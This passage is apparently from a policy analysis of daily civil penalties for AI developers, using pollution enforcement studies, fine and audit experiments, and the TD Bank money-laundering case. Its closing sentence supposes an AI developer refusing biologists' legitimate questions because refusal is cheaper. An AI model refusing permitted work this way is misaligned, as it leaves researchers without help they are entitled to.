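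| Simulated policy | Fines | Pollution damage | Share of plants that are high priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EPA's existing policy | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution damage unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
| Fines doubled for high priority violators | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |
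| Fines equal to the full extra damage | $55,240 | $1.32 million | 1.7% |

If penalties did not escalate, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher for the same total fines. Keeping damage constant would require about six times as much in fines. Increasing the penalties further would reduce damage much less. Doubling fines on the worst offenders would reduce it by only about 3 percent, and making violators pay for all the additional damage they do would reduce it by 14 percent while increasing fines 173-fold.

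The estimates are imprecise, especially the sixfold increase in fines. The model also omits small improvements in how a plant operates, because the national data record only large investments. Blundell and colleagues suspect that the omission leads them to understate the value of escalation.

They also found that fines cost plants more than their face value. For the most common type of plant, an investment in pollution control was as unwelcome as a $450,000 fine. Census data put the average cost of such an investment at $1.1 million or more, which implies that each dollar of fines cost a plant about $2.40 once legal work and damage to its reputation are included. If AI developers care as much about their reputations, the effective penalty is larger than the fine itself.

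A constant daily penalty is not escalation in this sense, because the hundredth day costs no more than the first, even though the total rises. A law could set a lower rate for the first month and a higher one afterwards, which would spare a company the higher rate if it quickly fixed an honest mistake. The lower rate would still have to be high enough to make having a program worthwhile. On the earlier assumptions, a developer that expected to pay less than $316,000 for each day of delay would gain by putting the program off until the higher rate began. That requirement is stricter than the EPA's practice of treating first violations leniently, as in Harrington's model.

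### Pollution on unwatched days

Some air monitors operate only once every six days, on a schedule that the EPA publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure pollution on the other five days. It was significantly worse, by about 1.6 percent on average. The gap came from brief reductions on monitored days, mostly when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

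The average gap was small, at 1.6 percent, but some places had much larger gaps. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

Some local authorities may also switch monitors off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether monitors stopped recording on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33 percent fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. These patterns suggest deliberate shutoffs but don't prove them, since monitors can also fail for innocent reasons.

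A daily penalty works only if someone can tell on which days the violation occurred. If the only evidence comes from an annual audit with a known date, a developer could staff its incident-response team for the audit and reassign the engineers the following week. The government could then prove almost no days of violation, however high the daily rate. This kind of gaming is harder for a developer than for a polluting plant when it involves staff, because staffing a team takes longer than turning down a furnace, but a developer can move computing power from safety tests to product development in minutes. Automatic logs that the developer cannot edit, together with unannounced checks, would address the problem better than a higher rate.

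### When enforcement weakens

Most of these researchers studied what happens when enforcement increases, but the effects of reducing it have become more relevant since 2025. In March of that year, the EPA told its enforcement staff not to shut down any stage of energy production without an imminent and substantial threat to health or a specific legal requirement. It also announced that it would reconsider a 2024 rule requiring some chemical plants to hire outside auditors after an accident. The Justice Department later filed far fewer civil cases against polluters. Vought's freeze on maximum penalties is a minor change by comparison, because the previous year's adjustment was only 2.6 percent.

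It is too early to measure what this has done to pollution. If the deterrent effect of a fine falls by more than half in the second year, as Shimshack and Ward's figures suggest, plants could still have been responding in 2025 to fines from 2024, and much of that effect would have worn off by the end of 2026. The EPA compiles its national emissions inventory every three years, and the next one is due to cover 2026.

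In March 2020 the EPA announced that it would generally not seek penalties from companies that missed monitoring or reporting duties because of the pandemic. Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson found that after that, air pollution rose in counties with many industrial sites releasing toxic chemicals, relative to counties with few. The pandemic also changed traffic and production, so it is hard to know how much of the difference the policy caused.

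The daily maximums did not change during the recent decline in enforcement. A developer deciding whether to build a safety program whose benefits will take years to arrive would consider who is likely to enforce the law over those years, and might give a federal penalty much less weight. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue, which would partly protect against a decline in federal enforcement.

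### What nobody has isolated

None of this research measures the effect of setting penalties by the day. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act allowed daily penalties in every state and year studied, so the researchers had no comparison group of plants facing a single charge per violation. Shimshack and Ward found that a fine reduced violations by two-thirds. The law allowed regulators to calculate that fine by the day, but they had settled on a sum equal to about two days of penalties.

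Even the effect of a fine's size is hard to estimate. In a second version of their analysis, Shimshack and Ward used the logarithm of the fine amount instead of a yes-or-no measure of whether there was a fine. A 1 percent increase in fines was associated with a 0.11 percent reduction in violations. Taken literally, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7 percent. But in most years a jurisdiction imposed no fine at all, so the estimate largely reflects the difference between some fine and none. A legislator can't use it to determine whether a $200 million fine would deter better than a $1 million fine.

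The closest thing to a test of higher potential penalties is Sarah Stafford's 2002 study of hazardous waste. She compared violations before and after a change in federal rules that increased the possible penalty. According to Shimshack and Ward, violations fell. But Stafford had no data on the penalties that plants actually paid, and the rule change did not introduce daily penalties.

A better test would compare states that switched from charging per violation to charging per day with states that did not, while inspections and the typical penalty for a short breach stayed the same. Researchers could then check whether long violations became shorter. AI law would provide this contrast if another state adopted a daily fine while New York and California kept their per-violation fines. But there would be too few developers to support strong statistical conclusions, and most of them would be subject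 to all three laws at once.

The pollution research supports the basic premise that companies respond when regulators make violations expensive. The case for counting days still rests on the economic argument that each further day of delay should cost the company more money.

### From paper mills to a handful of developers

The small number of frontier AI developers may not be much of an obstacle to deterrence. The 217 mills in Shimshack and Ward's study were spread over 23 regulatory jurisdictions, or about nine in each, which is close to the number of frontier developers. If mills in groups of that size learned from one another's fines, AI companies probably would too, since their lawyers follow every case in the industry.

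The rarity of fines is a bigger problem. The mills received 24 fines in nine years, or about one for every 80 mill-years. At that rate, a regulator with ten developers would fine one of them every eight years. If the effect again faded within about two years, developers would usually have no recent example to learn from. To maintain the effect, the regulator would have to penalize a developer every year, which would be fair only if developers broke the rules that often.

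Each mill also reported how much it polluted every month, and anyone could compare that figure with the limit in its permit. Fines worked partly because managers knew what would count as a violation and how to avoid it. AI safety programs have no comparable measure. An inspector can count the people on an incident-response rota, but whether they would stop a dangerous model in time is a matter of judgment, and a developer can contest that judgment in court for years.

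The political limits on penalties also differ. Blundell and colleagues note that the EPA avoids driving plants out of business over small infractions because it would lose political support. Closing a paper mill matters a great deal to one town, while a penalty that seriously threatened one of a few leading AI companies would matter to investors, the military and a president worried about competition with China. An AI regulator might therefore feel pressure to settle long before the penalty became ruinous.

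## Experiments on inspection, auditing and fines

A paper mill that pollutes less after a regulator fines its neighbor might have improved without the fine. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who faces an auditor, an inspector or a fine. They have tested parts of a daily-penalty system one at a time, on Indian factories, Israeli parents, taxpayers and laboratory volunteers.

### Who chooses the auditor

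Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high potential to pollute to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, much as developers would hire their own auditors and licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

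Under the old system, the audits were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but when a second team measured the same chimneys soon afterwards, 59 percent of its readings were over the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably never took them.

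For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor by lottery, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat a fifth of the readings unannounced. In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors.

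More accurate auditing would lower the daily penalty a government needs. Across all pollutants, auditors missed about 65 percent of violations under the old system, net of errors in the other direction, and about 14 percent under the new one. Consider the $73 million safety program in the earlier example, with one audit a year and a one-year look-back period. If AI auditors erred at the same rates, the developer would have to expect a penalty of about $571,000 a day under the old system, or about $233,000 under the new one, before having the program became cheaper than going without it.

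Honest audits also reduced pollution, though this result is less certain. Six months after the last audit, average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are.) A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

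Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was below one and a half times the limit. If an AI regulator charged daily penalties only for the most glaring gaps, better auditing would probably do little to reduce moderate ones.

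In the trial, about 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for that. Especially dirty plants seem to have been more likely not to submit one. A law that relies on audits therefore needs a penalty for skipping them, and the FRONTIER Act includes one.

The four changes were introduced together, so how much each contributed is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

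Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder in AI, where few firms have the expertise and an auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for this reason. Repeat checks would be easier to adopt. A second team could rerun a fifth of a developer's safety tests without announcing which ones.

### Why extra inspections did little

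The same research group ran a second trial in Gujarat, this time on the regulator's own inspectors. In a sample of 960 plants, they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen treatment group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

The extra inspections were poorly targeted because they were assigned at random. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the plants most likely to face a serious penalty. Using a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Even so, the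 regulator had poor information about which plants polluted, and better monitoring would have helped it more.

There are perhaps ten frontier developers, so a regulator could visit nearly all of them and would mainly have to choose what to examine inside each one. The Gujarat result seems relevant to that choice. Two more days reading a well-kept framework would add little, while an employee's tip that the on-call rota is empty would show inspectors where to look. Random checks are still useful, because a company can prepare if it can predict what inspectors will examine.

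### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known experiment on fines, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly selected centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

| Average late pickups per center per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
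|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Ten centers is a small sample, and two more dropped out because their records were incomplete. But each of the six fined centers had a larger increase than any of the other four. If the fine had no effect, a random draw would produce that pattern once in 210 times.

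Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and concede that their data can't show which is right. In the first, parents had limited their lateness because they didn't know what the center would do if they were often late. It might, for example, expel the child. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was paying 10 shekels. In the second, parents had seen the teacher's staying late as a favor they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned the favor into a service with a price, and they bought more of it. The price was reasonable, since half an hour of babysitting in Israel then cost between 7.50 and 10 shekels.

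If the first explanation is correct, the danger in AI regulation is a low maximum penalty. A developer without a safety program may fear lawsuits, a ban or a public scandal, and a law that charges $1 million once might reassure it that the government plans nothing worse. A daily penalty with no cap on the total would not reassure it in this way. If the second explanation is correct, any penalty, including a daily one, could weaken a developer's sense of duty, and it would have to be large enough to make up for that loss.

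In later surveys, online respondents imagined themselves in the day-care situation or a similar one about income tax. They said they would comply more when there was a fine, and went back to their old answers once it was removed. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but these results are a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) had participants accept payment in advance for a task that required real work. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same whether the fine for breaking the agreement was zero, small or proportional to the extra work. Fines paid to the partner made people who cared about others less reliable and self-interested people more reliable, and these effects offset each other in the average. When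 the fine went to the experimenter instead, people who cared about others also became more reliable, apparently because the payment no longer looked like compensation for the partner.

Civil penalties usually go to the government, but who receives the money can affect how much people spend on preventing harm. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants could spend points to reduce the chance of an accident that would cost another person 300 points. If the accident happened, they paid 270 points, either to the victim or as a fine. A purely selfish player who was indifferent to risk would have spent 45 points on prevention in both cases. Participants spent significantly more when they would owe the victim than when the fine went to a charity. The difference disappeared when the fine was shared among the participants.

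This slightly favors liability after harm, but both payments in the experiment came after an accident, so it can't show how either would compare with a penalty for missing precautions. *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large* (Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues, 2022) held the chance of detection fixed and found that fines deterred more when the enforcers kept the money. A government would have to weigh the added deterrence against the temptation it gives an agency to report violations that didn't happen.

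### Certainty against severity

In Becker's model, doubling a fine has the same effect on a risk-neutral company as doubling the chance of paying it. Experiments only partly support criminologists' long-held view that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

Lana Friesen's *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012) simulated regulatory compliance in a laboratory and found that raising the fine deterred violations more than an equivalent increase in the chance of punishment. Laboratory experiments on tax compliance tend to find the opposite. James Alm's review *What Motivates Tax Compliance?* (2019) estimates that a 10 percent increase in the audit rate raises reported income by 1 to 2 percent, while a 10 percent increase in the fine raises it by less than 1 percent. By those estimates, the audit rate has perhaps twice the effect of the fine, but both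 effects are small.

Researchers running a field trial can vary the chance of an audit more easily than they can vary legal penalties. In Denmark, Henrik Kleven and colleagues sent letters telling some taxpayers that they had a 50 percent chance of an audit and others that an audit was certain. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) reports that the letters increased the income people declared, and that the warning of a certain audit had the larger effect. But there was almost no cheating on income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax office. For an AI regulator, the equivalent of those reports would be records that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's log of when a model was running.

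A trial in Uruguay came closest to testing both factors on companies. Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues sent letters to more than 20,000 firms, varying the stated probability of an audit and the size of the penalty. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023) reports that firms paid more tax after reading about audits, but that firms told of higher probabilities or penalties did not respond as a careful calculation would predict. The reminder that audits happen seems to have influenced firms more than the stated probability did.

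I would not put a single number on how far the certainty of punishment outweighs its severity. Enforcement theory offers better, practical reasons to favor detection, such as the fact that a company's assets limit the fine it can pay. The second Gujarat trial also shows that more inspections do not necessarily make punishment more certain, since a visit that finds nothing serious leads to no penalty.

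### Charges that grow with delay

None of these experiments varied whether a penalty grew the longer a violation lasted. The Haifa fine was flat, so a parent who was already 11 minutes late could stay away until 4:30 at no extra charge. The researchers reported how many pickups were late but not how late they were, so the results don't show whether parents also came later. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American day-care centers charge a large fee that rises in proportion to the delay and seem to have few late parents. They had not measured this, but they suggested a study comparing the two systems, which would be an inexpensive way to learn something about daily penalties.

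The closest comparable trial took place in Surat, Gujarat, where factories already had devices that sent live readings of their particle emissions to the regulator. The regulator randomly assigned half of 344 factories to a market in which they had to hold permits for their emissions. The rest stayed under the usual rules, which Pande and Ryan (2023), two of the economists who worked on the Gujarat trials, describe as relying on "large, infrequent penalties". J-PAL reports that emissions were 20 to 30 percent lower in the market group.

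Both groups had the monitors, so monitoring alone can't explain the difference. In the market, each additional day of pollution used up permits that a factory could have sold. This partly resembles a daily charge, but the regulator also capped the group's total emissions, and part of the reduction reflects how tight the cap was.

### From parents and small factories to a large company

A parent decides whether to be late alone and in a hurry, and may feel guilty about it, whereas a frontier developer would take months to decide whether to fund a safety program and would have lawyers estimate the penalty. The developer should behave more like the self-interested laboratory participants, who complied more when breaking an agreement cost them something. I doubt that a daily penalty would make developers less careful by relieving their guilt. The more likely problem is that a company pays a penalty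 it can afford and continues as before, as some large technology companies have done.

Guilt may still matter to people inside the company. Engineers might argue for an incident-response team because it is right, but a fine could turn the discussion to whether the team costs less than the penalty. None of these experiments tested an organization in which some members care about the rule and others about the budget.

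A trial in Minnesota suggests that professional advice can change how people respond to enforcement. The state wrote to 1,724 taxpayers to say that it would closely examine their next returns. In *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (2001), Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian found that people with low and middle incomes then reported more, while those with high incomes reported less tax than similar people who had received no letter. They suggest that wealthy taxpayers, who often have expert help, treat an audit as a negotiation and the return as an opening bid. The high-income group was small, but a developer's lawyers might well treat an auditor's first findings as the start of a negotiation too.

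Most of the Gujarat factories were textile plants, and all had reported capital of less than about $2 million, so they differed greatly from frontier AI developers. But their managers judged accurately when the regulator would penalize them, cutting pollution where penalties were likely and ignoring the limit where they weren't. Lawyers would help a large company do this better. The finding about auditors should apply best to AI, because an AI auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has much the same reason to be lenient as a factory auditor. That incentive may be even stronger in AI, where losing one of ten possible clients would hurt an auditor more than losing one factory among hundreds.

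Ten developers are too few for a trial that compares companies, but a regulator could randomize within each company. It could randomly choose the dates of unannounced visits and the safety tests that a second team repeats, then compare the second team's results with the developer's. After a few years, the regulator would have a measured error rate for AI audits to replace the one from Gujarat used here.

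## Case records: daily penalties for failed anti-money-laundering programs

American banks already work under a rule much like the one proposed for AI developers. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the government require banks to run anti-money-laundering programs, and a bank that willfully fails to run one can owe a penalty for each day the failure lasts. In October 2024, federal prosecutors sought the full daily rate for the first time, against TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States.

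### What a bank must have, and what a day costs

A bank's program must include internal controls, an officer in charge of daily compliance, staff training, an independent audit, and checks on who its customers are and how they normally use their accounts. At a large bank, the controls include software that flags suspicious transactions. Analysts review the flags and send reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the act.

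Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section, 31 U.S.C. 5321, each day that a violation continues at each office or branch is a separate violation. The maximum penalty for a willful violation that involves no particular transaction is $25,000 in the statute and $71,545 after adjustment for inflation, according to eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* (2026). Such a violation lasting 200 days could cost a bank up to $14.3 million at one office, or $143 million at ten. In civil cases, recklessness counts as willfulness. A negligent violation carries a maximum penalty of $1,430, plus up to $111,308 if it is part of a pattern.

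The statute leaves room to dispute whether daily penalties apply to failed programs. Its sentence on daily counting cites section 5318(a)(2), which covers compliance procedures, but the duty to run a program is in section 5318(h). FinCEN applies the daily count to programs anyway, and TD Bank accepted a daily count in its settlement. An AI developer facing a nine-figure penalty might contest it, so an AI law should attach the daily count directly to the duty to run a safety program.

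Banking regulators can also use 12 U.S.C. 1818(i), which sets three tiers of daily penalties. The table shows the amounts written in the statute. Inflation adjustments have since raised them to about two and a half times those levels.

| Tier | What the regulator must show | Maximum per day | Maximum for 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A violation of a law, regulation, order or written agreement | $5,000 | $1 million |
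| 2 | A violation, reckless practice or breach of duty that is part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss to the bank, or brings a gain | $25,000 | $5 million |
| 3 | Knowing misconduct that knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss to the bank or a substantial gain | $1 million, or 1 percent of the bank's assets if that is less | $200 million |

These tiers reserve $1 million a day for deliberate misconduct, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets the same maximum penalty for a late document as for an incident-response team that a developer deliberately left unstaffed. But the top tier would need rewriting for AI, because it depends on losses to the bank and gains to the violator, while a missing AI safety program mainly endangers other people.

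### What TD Bank lacked

TD Bank had written policies, a compliance officer with relevant credentials and some of the necessary controls. The plea agreement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) describes parts of the program as "adequate on paper". But the bank's screening software skipped 92 percent of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These transactions were worth $18.3 trillion and included most checks and all domestic transfers through the main electronic network between banks. Employees proposed several times that the bank screen them, but managers rejected the proposals.

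Some of the controls the bank did have could hardly ever have worked. In 2020 it applied two existing screening rules to Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. The rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days, but customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. The next year, bank executives told their main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that they were monitoring Zelle. An AI developer could create a similar control by setting a risk threshold above the highest score its test can produce.

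FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found failures in all five parts of the program between 2012 and May 2024. Until about the summer of 2019, for example, one employee handled all requests to close suspicious retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion.

The bank's American anti-money-laundering program failed mainly because executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on the program in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 percent. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. One launderer, who moved over $470 million of that, bribed employees with $57,000 in gift cards.

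### How prosecutors counted ten years

The Justice Department used the criminal version of the daily penalty, which allows up to $500,000 a day. The department and the bank agreed that the violation ran for 3,590 days, from January 1, 2014, to October 30, 2023. At the maximum daily rate, that came to $1.795 billion. They added the bank's agreed gain of $723,098, took off 20 percent for partial cooperation, and subtracted about $2 million because the bank had taken back executives' bonuses. The resulting fine of $1.43 billion was 80 percent of the statutory maximum, compared with 19 percent in the Gwaltney water-pollution case.

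Here the daily count clearly increased what the company paid. The fine range under federal sentencing guidelines was $300 million to $600 million. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) calculates that the daily method produced a fine nearly three times the top of that range.

FinCEN's civil penalty is harder to reconstruct because FinCEN did not break the figure down. At the maximum of $69,733 a day, counting each day once, the penalty for the whole period from the start of 2012 would be about $315 million. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion, so it must also have counted branches or unfiled reports. The bank had more than 1,100 branches. If FinCEN counted all of them, the maximum would be about $77 million for a single day and over $15 billion for 200 days, which is so high that it is almost no help in predicting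 what a company will pay.

| Authority | Penalty | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1.89 billion, including forfeited money | Guilty pleas, five years' probation, independent monitor for three years |
| FinCEN | $1.3 billion | Independent monitor for four years, review of past transactions |
| OCC | $450 million | Cap on total assets, approval needed for new branches and products |
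| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | Moving parts of the compliance work to the United States |

The agencies credited some payments against one another, so the bank paid $3.088 billion in total, according to Insurance Portal's *TD increases wealth management and insurance earnings by 43 per cent*. That was more than its 2023 net income of about $2.3 billion.

Nobody has published a full estimate of what TD saved. The $723,098 in the plea agreement is less than two days' worth of the daily fine, and it can't include the wages and software costs the bank avoided over a decade. FinCEN found that the bank knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers", but gave no total.

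TD's later spending is a rough guide to what a sound program would have cost. The bank spent $507 million on fixing its American program in fiscal 2025, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*. Some of that paid for repairing old damage, so a sound program would presumably have cost less each year. The maximum criminal fine of $500,000 a day comes to $182.5 million a year. If a sound program would have cost TD $200 million a year more than it was spending, paying that fine would have been cheaper, even if the bank had been certain to be fined. The total of $3.088 billion works out at about $860,000 a day, or $314 million a year. A fixed daily rate can therefore be too low for a large bank even if it would ruin a small one.

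### What changed TD's spending

An earlier one-time penalty had not fixed the bank's program. In 2013, FinCEN and the OCC fined it $37.5 million for not reporting suspicious activity connected to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. That equals 75 days of penalties at the daily rate prosecutors later used. The bank then went about eight years without substantially updating its screening software.

Inspections had little effect either. In 2015 the OCC told the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. Managers twice shelved the project, partly because of its cost, while compliance executives told examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was under way. The regulator had found the problem, but the bank could keep saving money because no penalty followed. So the detection rate in the earlier formula has to be the chance that a regulator both finds a violation and penalizes it. FinCEN also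 found that managers who knew about the largest gaps did not tell the bank's regulators how big they were.

TD also failed to learn from another bank's punishment, whereas the paper mills seemed to learn from penalties against other mills. In February 2018, another American bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped testing whether its alert thresholds were too high. TD's compliance executives discussed the case and assured an oversight committee that their own bank did such testing. TD had effectively stopped by then, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of about 40 screening rules.

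The threat of a daily penalty hardly influenced TD's managers, who had little reason to expect one. Congress had written daily counting into the 1970 act, but Monaco acknowledged in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea* that the Justice Department had never sought the maximum daily fine from any financial institution. The daily maximum in an AI law could also go unused for years.

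The bank increased its spending once it was under investigation. It nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, before any agency had announced a penalty or a growth restriction. It may have been trying to reduce both, since prosecutors reward companies that start fixing problems early.

The restrictions that followed gave the bank a reason to continue. A fine for past days stays the same however quickly a company improves afterwards, but the asset cap lasts as long as the OCC's order does, so each month of delay loses the bank more business. If the bank misses its deadlines, the OCC can also make it cut its assets by up to 7 percent for each year of noncompliance. At its 2023 size of $367 billion, that would be about $26 billion. In effect, the cap is a periodic penalty payment that grows with the size of the business and that lawyers can't negotiate down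 at the end.

TD expected to spend about $500 million more on the work in fiscal 2026, with milestones running into 2027. Its American retail business has remained profitable under the cap. TD Bank Group (2025) reported that the unit's adjusted quarterly profit rose 27 percent from a year earlier, in U.S. dollars, despite the added compliance costs.

Wells Fargo spent longer under a growth restriction. Its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its risk management. By 2023, the bank had about 10,000 more people in risk and control work than in 2018 and was spending about $2.5 billion more a year on it, according to chief executive Charles Scharf's letter to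 shareholders.

The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after more than seven years. Other regulators imposed billions of dollars in further penalties during that time, so the cap alone doesn't explain the spending. The cap also didn't work quickly. In 2021 the OCC fined the bank another $250 million, partly for falling behind on a 2018 order.

The two cases suggest that investigations started the spending, and growth restrictions helped sustain it. The AI equivalent of a growth restriction would be to bar a developer from releasing new models until its missing function works. A company racing its competitors might fear that ban more than a penalty of $1 million a day, but a regulator might also hesitate to impose it because customers would lose access to better models. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to such a ban, since it would forbid deployment until a developer complies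 with the federal testing program.

### Smaller penalties and personal liability

Most banks that break the rules pay far smaller penalties than TD did. In December 2021, FinCEN fined CommunityBank of Texas $8 million for willfully failing to maintain an adequate program from 2015 to 2019. Even at the statute's unadjusted $25,000 a day, without counting each branch separately, four years of violations would have allowed a $36.5 million penalty. The bank paid about a fifth of that, which is close to Gwaltney's ratio, so TD's 80 percent looks like the exception.

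A fine on the company may also leave the people who made the decisions unpunished. The officers in charge of TD's global and American programs both listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments in annual self-assessments. The bank later took back some bonuses, including the chief executive's, according to *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*. This initially reduced the fine by about $2 million, roughly 0.1 percent of the total.

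The civil penalty statute also covers directors, officers and employees. In December 2014, FinCEN used it to assess a $1 million penalty against Thomas Haider, who was chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram until 2008. Swindlers had persuaded people to send money through MoneyGram outlets, some of which took part in the fraud. FinCEN said that Haider had failed to cut off outlets he had good reason to suspect.

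Haider argued that only the company could be penalized for a failed program. A federal judge in Minnesota rejected that argument in January 2016. Haider settled the next year for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

Personal liability can apply to people who have already left the company. Haider had been gone for six years when FinCEN acted, and still had to pay. But the compliance officer may be the wrong person to penalize. In its 2012 case against MoneyGram, the Justice Department found that sales executives had rejected recommendations to close suspect outlets. An AI law that made only the head of safety liable could drive good candidates away from the job while leaving the executives who set its budget free of liability. It would be better to hold liable whoever refuses a documented request for staff.

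MoneyGram forfeited $100 million in 2012 and promised to improve. In 2018 it agreed to forfeit another $125 million, after its new system for blocking fraudulent transfers had performed badly for more than a year while the company was under close supervision.

### Cases that prosecutors choose

The government penalized TD for lacking a working program, but only after criminals had used the bank for years. Arrests and prosecutions of launderers exposed much of what went wrong. So the case doesn't show how the government would treat a bank with the same gaps but no known laundering, which is the situation that matters most for AI. A jury or judge might find a billion-dollar fine harder to accept if nobody had been hurt.

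We also can't measure how often the rule works by counting enforcement cases. The records omit banks that built sound programs because they feared a daily penalty, as well as banks with gaps as bad as TD's that nobody has found.

The facts were partly negotiated. TD and the prosecutors agreed on the start date, the end date and the bank's gain, and the bank promised not to contradict the agreed account in public. Those facts are probably accurate, but both sides had reasons to agree on figures that produced an acceptable total.

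Researchers could learn more by comparing other banks' compliance spending before and after October 2024. If banks with weak programs increased their spending faster than banks with strong ones, that would be some evidence that the fine deterred others. Researchers would need confidential examination ratings to tell the two groups apart.

### Too many reports and too few customers

Heavy penalties can lead banks to report so many transactions that the reports become less useful. Előd Takáts modeled this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank sees signs that a transaction may be criminal but can't be sure. It is fined if it fails to report one that turns out to be laundering, but not if it raises a false alarm. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious, until investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. Takáts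 found American data consistent with this and suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

AI developers could respond in the same way to penalties for unreported safety incidents. Suppose a developer has ten serious incidents a year and 1,000 trivial ones, and its regulator has time to study 50 reports. If the developer reports only the serious incidents, the regulator can study them all. If it reports everything without ranking the reports, the regulator has only about a 5% chance of studying any given serious incident. A penalty for lacking an incident-response team creates less pressure to report everything than a penalty for each missed report.

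Banks can also protect themselves by turning customers away. In a 2018 study, the U.S. Government Accountability Office estimated that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for high-risk types of customers because those customers attracted closer regulatory attention. Penalties are only part of the reason. The Treasury concluded in its 2023 strategy on the problem that profitability was the main factor, though compliance costs make some customers unprofitable. An AI developer might likewise refuse biologists' legitimate questions if refusing is cheaper than assessing them.

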